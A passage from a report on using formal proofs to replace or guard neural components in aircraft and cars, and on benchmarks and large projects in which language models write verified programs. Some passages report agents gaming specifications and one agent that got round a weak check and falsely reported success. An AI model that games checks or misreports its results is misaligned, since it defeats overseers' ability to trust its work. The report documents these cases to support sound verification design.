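However, the diagram does less than the table because it stores only the best advisory for each state and discards the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores when there are several intruders. Julian and colleagues also describe averaging the scores over several possible states when the sensors leave the intruder's position uncertain. The diagram is therefore an exact substitute only when there is a single intruder whose position is known.

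A component that agrees with the table also reproduces the table's mistakes. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten properties that the Reluplex study had verified on some of the networks, and found that four failed on at least one table. They leave open whether the table or the properties should count as correct.

They also report that five of the networks agreed with the tables in only 57% to 70% of the states that call for a turn, while Julian and colleagues had found 90% to 94% for their single large network. Part of the gap may come from a change in the tables, because the earlier one had 120 million states and the new ones have about 450 million. Julian's group probably trained the networks on an older version.

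### Cars and small robots

A cruise controller has no table to copy. Passengers want a smooth ride and low fuel consumption, which are hard to specify completely, but the safety condition, that the car must not hit the one in front, is simple.

Suppose that the gap is d, the car is closing it at speed c, its brakes can reduce that speed at a rate of at least B, and the controller decides again after T seconds. In a simplified version of the model that Teuber and colleagues use, the controller may choose acceleration a if

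d > cT + aT²/2 + (c + aT)²/(2B)

The terms with T alone are the distance by which the gap shrinks before the next decision, and the last term is the distance the car then needs to brake. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second, brakes that achieve 5 metres per second squared and one decision per second, holding the speed requires a gap of more than 20 metres. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared requires more than 25.4 metres, so at a gap of 22 metres the controller may hold the speed but not accelerate.

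ModelPlex, a tool that works with KeYmaera X, derives such conditions automatically from a safety proof. The proof covers a permissive controller that may always brake and may do anything else that satisfies the condition. The safety theorem also applies to any controller that stays within these limits, including a neural network trained for comfort. A verifier can check whether a controller satisfies the condition before deployment, as in the aircraft study, or a monitor can check it at runtime.

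A monitor derived in this way is a formula about real numbers, so a computer that rounds might evaluate it wrongly near the limit. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a pipeline that produces an executable controller, with proofs that account for the difference between real and computer arithmetic. VeriPhy uses CakeML's verified compiler, so the proofs also cover the machine code.

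These proofs still depend on B and the sensor readings being right. ModelPlex can generate a second monitor that compares the car's actual motion with the model, and this would detect a fall in braking from 5 to 3 metres per second squared. But by then the stopping distance would have grown from 10 metres to almost 17, and no theorem guarantees that the car would have that much room.

ROSCoq produces the controller itself rather than a guard for an existing one. Abhishek Anand and Ross Knepper of Cornell presented it in 2015 as a framework for writing robot programs in Coq. Their example steers an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot, to a requested position. The program calculates with exact real numbers, so the proof doesn't have to deal with rounding. The numbers come from the Nijmegen library, in a much faster form than the one that was too slow for the root-finder. Axioms describe the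 robot's imperfections, such as how far its actual speed may differ from the commanded speed. Anand and Knepper proved properties of the whole system under these axioms and ran the program on the robot. If a wheel slips more than the axioms allow, the theorem no longer applies.

These tasks are simple enough that engineers had working controllers before neural networks. The proofs show that a safe controller is feasible, but not how comfortable or efficient it is compared with a learned one.

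### Trying to specify a pedestrian detector

To extract a pedestrian detector, one would have to prove a theorem like this in Rocq:

```
forall x : image, {Pedestrian x} + {~ Pedestrian x}
```

The theorem has the same form as the one for Ringer and colleagues' pattern matcher, with a yes or no for every image x, but the difficulty is defining `Pedestrian`.

A definition of a person in terms of pixels, such as a head-shaped region above a body-shaped one with two legs below, would exclude people who crouch, carry umbrellas or stand behind parked cars, and would include some statues. A developer could add a clause for each exception, but the list has no obvious end, and the only way to tell whether a clause is right is to look at pictures and judge.

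A definition could instead refer to the world, so that an image contains a pedestrian if a person was standing in front of the camera when it took the picture. Safe driving depends on this, but a person and a life-size poster of that person can produce identical pixels, so no function of the pixels gives the right answer in both cases. The theorem would be false without further assumptions, such as that there are no posters.

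The remaining option is to use human judgement and say that an image contains a pedestrian if most people who look at it think so. This is reasonably precise, but the only way to evaluate it is to ask people. For a finite set of labelled images, the specification would be a table, as with ACAS Xu, and a program that memorised the labels would satisfy it. Unlike the ACAS Xu table, which covers every state the system can look up, this table would cover almost none of the pictures a car will take, so the theorem would not apply to new pictures.

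Leaving `Pedestrian` undefined and assuming the theorem as an axiom does not help either. The extracted program would then lack a detector, and the natural choice for one is a neural network.

Supporters of verification can reply that partial properties are still worth proving. The most common is robustness, which means that no change of at most ε to each pixel alters how the network classifies a given image. Most of the image benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe have this form. One uses a network with 138 million parameters, with changes that range from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. Robustness matters because changes too small for people to see may otherwise flip a network's answer.

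A program that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust, so if robustness were the whole specification, extraction could return that program. The property also covers only the area around images that somebody chose. The traffic-sign benchmark uses three test images for each of its three networks and five sizes of change, for a total of 45 questions. The benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, uses deliberately small networks that classify only about 60% of the original images correctly. When a network gets an image wrong, a proof of robustness around that image shows only that small changes to it produce the same wrong answer.

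A more ambitious approach is to model the camera, as another benchmark does for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent conditions such as lighting, then passes the image to the steering network. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a property of the steering can be specified in terms of the aircraft's position and heading, and a verifier can check it over a whole range of positions. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and nobody has a formal specification for the generator either.

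### Guarding the network

If engineers have to keep a network, they can surround it with proved code, as in the Simplex architecture. In the cruise control example, a monitor checks the network's choice before the car acts on it, and the fallback is to brake. The proof ensures that braking is still sufficient whenever the monitor has to intervene.

The numbers above show how cautious the monitor can make the car. With one decision per second, it makes the car slow down once the gap shrinks to 20 metres, but with ten, the limit is 11 metres. Engineers can therefore recover much of the lost performance by running the monitor more often, without changing the network or the brakes.

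Several researchers have proposed adding a safety net to the ACAS Xu networks that stores parts of the original table and uses them where the network is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues cite a measured size of about 65 megabytes for networks with such a net, more than 20 times the size of the exact diagram. This figure is for a setting that fixes one of the table's parameters, so the complete version would be larger. If a task has a complete specification, a guarded network may be the worst option, because its answers are approximate and it needs extra code and more memory.

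Neither Boniol and colleagues nor Teuber and colleagues measured how often a guard would intervene, but the disagreement between networks and tables gives a rough indication. If the comparison with the newer tables is fair, a safety net that corrected every difference would intervene in 30% to 43% of the listed states that call for a turn. A monitor based on a safe region should intervene less often, because several advisories can be safe in the same state. Neither rate would translate directly into interventions per flight, since real encounters are not spread evenly over the table.

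A low intervention rate in trials would also not make the guard unnecessary. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, and a guard would rarely have intervened in most test flights. But when they tried to prove the network safe, they found it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because of unlikely gusts.

Perception is the hardest learned component to guard, because a monitor needs correct input. If a network is the only source for a pedestrian's position, a proved monitor that calculates braking distance from that position will let the car drive on when the network fails to detect the pedestrian. The monitor needs a separate sensor, such as radar or a laser scanner, that measures distance without recognising objects. Engineers can specify the property that nothing solid is within stopping distance. A car that enforces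 this property will also brake for things it could safely drive over, and the proof still depends on the sensor detecting every solid object.

### What aviation regulators ask for

European rules for learned components in aircraft are still being developed. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) described its approach in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The paper distinguishes systems that assist people (level 1), systems that act under human oversight (level 2) and systems that operate with little or no human intervention (level 3). EASA expects evidence including representative training data, robustness tests, a clear role for people and monitoring in service. A developer must show that the system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions for which it is intended.

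In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which the EASA consultation page presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, but not yet reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 it released a draft of its third guidance paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August.

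None of this requires a developer to prove anything about a network or to replace it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but has not yet issued guidance on which tools and methods meet them. Formal results could still serve as evidence. For instance, Bak and Tran's proof for drones flying faster than 1,000 feet per second resembles a claim about an operational domain, although the drone would have to use the rounded version of the system.

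EASA's approach to development tools may matter more for program extraction. Its conference paper suggests that a tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. A language model that writes a program together with a proof could meet this condition, because a proof assistant checks its output.

### Options for each task

The table lists the tasks roughly from most to least completely specified. "Known state" means the sensors leave no significant doubt about where the intruder is.

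| Task | Specification | Proved program | Performance gap | Best present option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal collision avoidance, one intruder, known state | Complete: the table's advisories | Decision diagram, checked on every table entry | None in the advisories; faster than the networks on average | Replace the network |
| Horizontal collision avoidance, several intruders or uncertain state | Complete: the table with its scores | No compact one | Over 2 GB for the table, 2.4 MB for the networks | The table where it fits, otherwise guarded networks |
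| Driving a small robot to a position | Complete, within stated error limits | Yes, in ROSCoq | Not measured against a network | The proved program |
| Vertical collision avoidance | Safety only | Safe regions, but no full controller | Not measured | A table or network with a proved monitor |
| Keeping distance from the car in front | Safety only | Monitor and braking fallback | Larger gaps, depending on how often the monitor runs | A network with a proved monitor |
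| Recognising pedestrians | None apart from human labels | None | No proved program to compare | A tested network, with a monitor that uses a separate distance sensor |

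## Tests of language models that write programs with proofs

Where a proved program could replace or guard a learned component, somebody still has to write it and prove it correct. Researchers have measured how much of this work language models can do. Most of their tests use short programming tasks with a finished specification, so they measure the ability to write proofs separately from the other work in a real project.

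### The vericoding benchmark

The largest early test was *A benchmark for vericoding*, published in September 2025. It contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One task is to add two binary numbers given as lists of bits. The specification requires the result to be a list of bits whose value is the sum of the inputs' values.

The model receives the specification with gaps for the code and the proof, and fills in both. A script rejects known tricks, such as assuming a false statement. Then the language's checker examines the file. If the checker finds errors, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with five attempts for most tasks.

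| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Solved by the best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Tasks from the Verina collection, solved by at least one model | 87% | 47% | 25% |

The best-known figures, in the top row, combine the successes of nine models, so no single model did that well. Some of the tasks also differed between the three languages, but the gap is just as wide for the Verina tasks, which exist in all three.

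The gap exists mainly because Dafny does more of the proof itself. It turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, so the model only has to supply loop invariants and an occasional intermediate fact. In Lean, the model has to write the steps of the proof or find a command that can complete them. Verus also uses a solver, but its proofs must rule out overflow because Rust's integers have a maximum size, unlike Dafny's. Dafny's automation means that users have to trust the whole verifier and solver, instead of a small kernel like Lean's.

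*A benchmark for vericoding* suggests that the Lean score was also low because models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics and because the test showed them the state of their proof only five times, while a person writing Lean sees it after every step. Part of the gap therefore came from the test's design, and later systems that gave models constant access to Lean did much better.

### One year of results on Verina

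Several groups have since used Verina, a set of 189 short tasks in Lean. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) has models write programs with loops and changing variables, as most programmers do, and prove them correct in Lean. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has models plan each program and its proof together. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) presents EasyProver, which searches for proofs about existing programs.

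| System | Date | What the model had to write | Verina score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models in the vericoding benchmark | September 2025 | Code and proof | 25% together, 15% for the best |
| WybeCoder | March 2026 | Code with loops, and proof | 74%, including disproofs |
| P³ | August 2026 | Code that follows a prescribed method, and proof | 77% |
| EasyProver | October 2026 | Proof or refutation only | 100% |

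EasyProver had an easier task than the system that scored 77%, because its programs were fixed and it could succeed by proving a program incorrect. The rise from 77% to 100% therefore doesn't measure two months' progress. By December 2025 the company Harmonic had already resolved 183 of the 189 tasks in this way, proving 160 programs correct and 23 incorrect, so the score on proofs alone rose only from 97% to 100% in 2026. Scores for writing code and proof together rose more, from 25% to over 70%, although the newer systems also had far more computing time per task. For its best result, WybeCoder used Claude Opus 4.5 and was allowed 16 independent attempts of up to 32 rounds each.

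Some Verina tasks have no solution. Gloeckle and colleagues let their models prove that no program could meet a specification, and the models proved this for 12 tasks. WybeCoder's 74% score therefore consists of about 128 proved programs and 12 disproofs. If P³'s version of Verina still contained those 12 specifications, P³ could not have scored above 94%.

Other tasks were too easy because the specification contained the answer. One task was to write a program that counts the numbers below a threshold. The specification required the result to equal a Lean expression that computes this count, so the model returned that expression, and the proof was trivial. When Gloeckle and colleagues added a second model to reject programs that merely wrapped such expressions, one of their scores fell from 75% to 52%. The rejected programs were correct but did not show that the model could find an algorithm.

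### How the agents search for proofs

In WybeCoder, a model first writes a program with its loop invariants, and Lean turns these into a list of statements to prove. An automatic solver tries each statement, and separate agents (copies of the model that can use tools) work on those that remain. If an agent finds that a statement cannot be proved, it requests a change to the program or an invariant, and the system keeps any earlier proofs that still apply. The system verified heapsort, a fairly intricate sorting algorithm, with 357 agents, but only after people had split the algorithm into three parts and specified each one. With three of the four models in the comparison, a single agent that kept revising its own file did better on Verina than this multi-agent system.

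P³ is meant to keep an agent from starting with a program that is hard to prove correct. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding the largest element of a list. The recursive program follows the same steps as its proof by induction. A program that goes through the list once and keeps track of the largest number so far is shorter, but proving it correct requires a lemma about every possible starting value, which is not part of the specification. An agent that starts with the shorter program does not discover that it needs the lemma until its proof fails, and may then have to start over.

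With P³, the agent sketches both the program and the proof, compares plans, and writes Lean code only after choosing one. The method beat two simpler ones by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points with each of four models on each of three benchmarks. Planning only the program helped less, which suggests the proof sketch matters. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

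EasyProver runs Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without extra training. Its search works as follows:

1. The system locks the file up to and including the theorem, so agents can change only the proof. They may try to prove either the theorem or its negation.
2. An agent examines what remains to be proved, looks for useful theorems in Lean's libraries, and tries many proof commands at once. It sees only a command that worked. In one example, this reduced about 30,000 tokens (fragments of text) to about 30.
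3. The agent can start further agents to try other strategies or prove helper lemmas. Each gets its own copy of the project and an empty history, and can start more agents.
4. When one of these agents finishes, it returns a proof, a counterexample or a partial result, without its failed attempts. The agent that started it reads the result without waiting for the others, and decides which approaches to continue or revise.
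5. When an agent has a complete proof, the system runs it through comparator, the checking tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs. The first accepted proof ends the search.

Up to 64 agents can work at once, and the hardest proofs required more than 300 in total. The search resembles Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, except that the language model reads the results to choose which branches to explore, instead of averaging scores.

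EasyProver also resolved 597 of 600 proof tasks from industrial verification projects. In an earlier study, specialised provers managed at most 3% of these tasks. But Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 without their search system, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the search and how much from a better model.

### Rust programs translated into Lean

Because EasyProver had solved nearly all the problems in the existing benchmarks, the same team built a harder benchmark called AEGIS. A model writes Rust programs for problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The tool Aeneas translates each program into Lean, and the team runs both versions on the same inputs to check that they agree. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 passed every stage. Another model then writes statements about each translated program for EasyProver to prove or refute.

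These proofs have to deal with details that programs written for Lean usually avoid. An addition may overflow, an array index may be out of range, and every loop becomes a separate function. One 67-line program sorts the values in even positions in ascending order and those in odd positions in descending order. Its translation has 281 lines, and the accepted proof has 336. The proof establishes only that the program finishes without an error and returns as many values as it received, not that the values are sorted.

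Ganguly and colleagues ran EasyProver on a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes each, and it proved 1,054 (52.7%). It proved 84% of statements about edge cases but only 31% of explicit contracts, and 67% of statements about easy problems but 38% of those about hard ones. One unresolved statement was that a 66-line merge sort with eight loops always finishes without an error.

Another test from the same month had a very different result. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected about a thousand competition problems, each with a Rust program, an expert-reviewed specification and a Verus proof. With one attempt and no feedback from the checker, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 14% of the programs correct. On a sample of 200 problems, ten rounds of repair raised its success rate from about 15% to 49%. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest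 with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, then also used Aeneas to translate the programs and specifications into Lean, and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5. It proved all 1,325 theorems about the 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

Both teams used translated Rust and recent models, but one model proved every VeriContest statement and the other proved only 52.7% of the AEGIS statements. The time limit explains little of this difference, since nine out of ten of the VeriContest proofs took less than nine minutes. A more likely reason is how the researchers chose the statements. VeriContest includes only problems for which its creators had found a proof, and they dropped any that an agent and then a person could not verify within about 40 minutes. A model wrote the AEGIS statements, and nobody knew beforehand whether they were true or how hard they would be to prove. Some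 of the unresolved ones may be false. The AEGIS result is therefore a better guide to how models perform on statements that nobody has screened. The VeriContest result shows that models can reliably prove statements of a kind that people and earlier models could already prove with effort.

The VeriContest proofs also needed little elaborate search. The model could try out proofs in Lean before submitting them, and 71% passed the first official check. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, proved all 50 of the theorems that took Opus longest. Claude Haiku 5.5, also cheaper, proved all ten theorems in a sample at medium effort, while the older Haiku 4.5 proved none of them.

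The whole run cost $1,792. The programs average about 37 lines, so the proofs cost roughly 5 cents per line of code, compared with $362 per line for seL4. The figures are not equivalent, because seL4's cost also covers its design and code, whereas people had already supplied the specification and code for each VeriContest program. The seL4 proof also depends on invariants that connect the whole kernel, while each VeriContest program is self-contained. But a simple runtime monitor is closer in size to these programs than to seL4, so the cost of running a model to write its proof may already be negligible.

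VeriContest leaves out floating-point arithmetic because Verus does not support it well enough, and AEGIS has only a few problems that use it. A monitor for a car or an aircraft works with measured distances and speeds, so its proof has to account for rounding. High scores on programs that handle whole numbers and lists are weaker evidence that a model can write that kind of proof.

### Correct programs that run too slowly

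Li and colleagues warn that a model can meet a Verina specification with an impractical program, such as one whose running time grows exponentially with input size. The specification defines the correct answer but doesn't limit the running time.

The effect is large in a test by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*. Their system writes Dafny programs for competition problems and uses the verifier's error messages to repair them, with up to 20 attempts. It solved 56% of 250 problems, compared with 12% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. The researchers then compiled the verified programs for the easy and medium problems to Python and ran the original competition tests:

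| Difficulty | Verified programs | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the failures the researchers observed in the proved programs was a wrong answer, but only 38 of the 127 programs were fast and small enough. This was partly because Dafny's translation into Python handles sets and maps slowly, and partly because some programs used slow algorithms that were easy to prove.

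Kreitz's square-root programs showed that equally valid proofs can give programs of very different speeds. A test that rewards only accepted proofs therefore favours whatever is easiest to prove. Li and colleagues give the example of finding a value in a sorted list. Checking every element is much easier to prove correct than binary search, which repeatedly halves the range. For a million elements, however, checking each one can take a million comparisons, compared with about 20 for binary search.

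They responded by adding a plain English instruction that names the expected method or running time, and by rejecting programs that ignore it. This works for a benchmark, but the check relies on judgement and is not part of the proof. For a monitor that must respond within a few milliseconds, engineers would still need a timing analysis like the one for seL4, or a specification that limits the number of steps.

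### Extraction and refinement

In all these tests, the model either writes a program and proves it correct or proves an existing program correct. No published test appears to cover program extraction in its original sense, where a model proves that a solution exists and a tool extracts the program from the proof. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) comes close because some of its examples are Rocq programs of the kind that people extract to OCaml or C, but its models prove properties of programs that people have already written.

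In Lean, such a test would fail if it stated the theorem as an ordinary existence claim, because `Classical.choose`, the function that takes a value from an existence proof, relies on the axiom of choice and yields no runnable program. The instructions for P³ forbid models from using it in place of an algorithm. A proper test would have to state the theorem in a form that keeps the data, such as `{r | ...}` in Rocq, and measure the speed of the extracted program as well as the success rate.

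Such a test would be interesting, but extraction might not greatly reduce the work of producing proved software. It saves the work of writing the program, which models already do well. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 wrote a working program from an English description for 98% of their problems, but proved only 14% of the programs at the first attempt. Extraction would still require the proof, which was the harder part. P³ already provides some of the benefit of extraction, since its plan gives the program and the proof the same structure. Its recursive program for finding the largest element of a list is essentially the one that extraction would produce from the proof by induction.

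Researchers have also tried stepwise refinement, the idea behind the B method. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) describes a tool in which the model chooses a refinement rule and writes the matching code. Automatic provers check the step, and after repeated failures the tool backtracks and has the model choose a different rule. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) applies a similar method to digital circuit design. An engine carries out the routine steps, and the model makes design choices when prompted. The engine accepts a choice only if it can prove that the resulting step is correct, so a bad choice can stop progress but cannot produce a wrong circuit, provided the rules are sound.

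### Beyond short, specified tasks

Most of these tests give the model the specification, but writing it is a large part of the work of building a real monitor. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to write specifications from English descriptions, it got 57% right. In one attempt without feedback, it produced a correct specification, program and proof together for only 7% of the problems. Newer models with access to a checker would presumably do much better on the proofs, but a checker helps less with the specification.

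The tasks are also small. Most solutions in the vericoding benchmark have fewer than 100 lines, and the VeriContest programs are short pieces of code that do one job. Li and colleagues built a harder benchmark from 108 open-source libraries. Each task includes several functions and theorems about how they work together. For a library that stores settings, for example, one theorem is that reading a setting returns the value last written to it, which depends on both the reading and the writing function. Even with a budget of $30 and three hours per task, the best result was 22%, compared with 77% on Verina. Models released since then may do better, but the gap suggests that success with single functions may not carry over to systems.

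Even this benchmark uses selected functions that the researchers remodelled in Lean, not the libraries' original code. *AutoSpec* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks do not systematically test agents on real-world programs translated mechanically by a tool. If a language model does the translation instead, it may change what the program does, and the proof would be about a different program.

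None of the tests measures maintenance. Each task ends when the checker accepts the proof, but engineers have to keep changing a program for years. seL4's developers found that even a small change to the code can require a great deal of new proof work. A test of maintenance would start with a large finished proof, change the specification, and measure the work needed to repair the proof.

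## Large projects in which AI wrote the proofs

In 2026, AI agents also wrote a compression library in Lean and proved it correct, proved that test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash, and proved security properties of the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal. None of these projects replaced a neural network, but their different approaches are relevant to program extraction. The compression library is a new program written inside a proof assistant, while the other two projects proved properties of existing software's machine code.

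### A compression library written for proof

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, ten AI agents built and proved it autonomously. One of the main theorems, slightly simplified, is:

```
if data is smaller than 1 GB, then
decompress (compress data level) = data
```

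One proof shows that decompressing a compressed file returns the original at every compression level. Others cover parts of the library such as its checksum and its Huffman codes, which represent frequent symbols with fewer bits.

This is the closest of the three projects to program extraction. The agents wrote functions in Lean and proved theorems about them, and Lean's compiler turned those same functions into the program, so nobody had to show that a separate C program behaves like the proved one. Users still have to trust the compiler and Lean's runtime system.

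Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem above, and it does not cover files that other programs have compressed. Covering those files requires formalising the file format. Senjak (2018) did this by hand in Coq for Deflate, the format zlib uses, and also proved, as in lean-zip, that decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Senjak believed this was the first such proof, and reported difficulties with memory use and running time.

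The kirancodes.me post describes how its author tested lean-zip with a Claude agent. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was proved and give up early. The agent ran 16 testing programs for about 19 hours. They found no memory faults in the code compiled from lean-zip, but they found two faults that the proofs did not cover.

One fault was in the function that Lean's runtime uses to reserve memory for an array of bytes. The function adds 24 bytes for a header to the requested size n without checking whether the sum fits in 64 bits. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and may read a whole file into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had the fault, so it affected other proved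 programs too.

The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which the agents had proved nothing about. The reader takes the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requests that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program. The standard `unzip` tool checks the size first.

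Exposing the first fault would have required a proof that includes the runtime, such as one about the complete compiled program. A theorem about the archive reader could have exposed the second.

### Proofs that 239 test programs never crash

Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this approach to existing software. They took 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software with random inputs. To use the service, developers write a fuzz harness, a small program that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. If the harness crashes on some input, the library probably has a bug.

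Random testing tries only some inputs, so the researchers turned each harness into a theorem that covers all inputs up to a certain size. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one executable for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that stop the program after an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour.
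2. A tool combines the executable with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this theorem by hand.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the repaired executable, and the agent proves that one.

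The extra checks in step 1 allow such a simple theorem to cover memory errors. A program without them can read past the end of an array and continue with wrong data. The checks make it crash instead, so a proof that it never crashes also shows that it never makes such an access.

In step 4, the agent could easily cheat by making the program exit immediately, before it can crash. The researchers therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and audited every change. Such precautions are necessary. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about agents that write and prove security software in the language Ada/SPARK, describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success.

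Each theorem states that the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes and every memory layout and operating system response that the model allows. The researchers can raise the size limit and have the agent repeat the proof. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. If a harness compresses its input, decompresses the result and stops when the decompressed data differs from the input, then proving that it never stops this way establishes the same property as lean-zip's theorem, but for existing C code and inputs below the limit.

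The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that they total about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some had gone undetected for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

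Finding these bugs was useful even to people who never rely on the proofs. But each theorem covers only the calls that its harness makes, so the guarantee is narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. Lim and colleagues constructed an example in which a function reads part of a data stream. When a caller asks for too many bytes, the function should limit the request to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the stream's total length. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the two numbers are equal, so the proof succeeds. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream would read 16 bytes past the end.

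Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with the standard C library glibc loaded separately. However, the proofs cover only single-threaded RISC-V executables that include musl, a smaller C library.

Extending the method to ordinary PCs is possible but harder. In October 2026 the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a complete x86 program that includes glibc, about six weeks after starting the project. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares this setting with RISC-V using the text-comparison function `strcmp`. In musl for RISC-V, `strcmp` has 14 instructions, 4 of them branches. The version that glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The proof had to cover that version because glibc calls it before the user's program starts. The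 proof assumes one particular processor model and that every request to the operating system for memory succeeds. The theorem still allows a crash during glibc's start-up.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes two cases in which Anthropic also went beyond proving the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format. It also wrote a new interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, and proved in Verus that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the usual Python interpreter.

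Python has no official formal definition, so the proof depends on a formal description that might be wrong. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences (around 850 programs at that rate) were known edge cases. Like the tests of Lean's integers, this comparison checks an assumption of the proof.

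### Signal's encryption in machine code

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, published in November 2026, aimed at security properties because a library can be free of crashes and still leak secrets. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) applied it to `libsignal`, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption protocol.

Two phones that use this protocol first perform a handshake called PQXDH to agree on a shared secret. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the conversation continues. The agents proved four properties:

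- Handshake secrecy means that an attacker who observes the handshake cannot learn the shared secret.
- Authentication means that an attacker cannot pose as one of the two users.
- Forward secrecy means that an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes secure again after such a theft, once the phones have exchanged new keys.

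Even if a protocol's design has these properties, a programming mistake such as reusing an old key can destroy them in the implementation. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

People worked with one agent to write the specification in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, using a formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the specification people had approved, so an agent could not succeed by proving an easier theorem. Lean's developers had already fixed the kernel faults reported that summer.

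The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), an announcement dated the same day, gives the total as over three million lines, so the counts are only a rough guide. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code.

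These 26,000 lines are a tiny share of the total, but they are about three times the number of lines of C in seL4 in 2009. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need more than six weeks of full-time work to read them once. Some of the lines belong to the processor model, which later projects can reuse.

DeepMind checked the specification by restoring two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed, in a separate copy of the code. In both cases the agents proved that the resulting version was insecure, which would have been impossible if the specification had been too weak to exclude the bugs. The test is convincing for those two, but DeepMind knew about them in advance, so the result gives little idea of how many unknown mistakes the specification would miss.

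The theorems also cover only a compiled program that uses `libsignal` for conversations between two people, not the whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. The Anthropic proofs have a similar limit, though the properties proved for Signal are much stronger.

### Length, labour and cost

Two smaller projects give better information about labour and cost. Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a blockchain programming language. A borrow checker rejects programs that could use data unsafely. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses, without changing its executable code.

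| Project | Length of proof | Time or cost | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, from specification to C code | about 200,000 lines | 11 person-years | Specification and proof |
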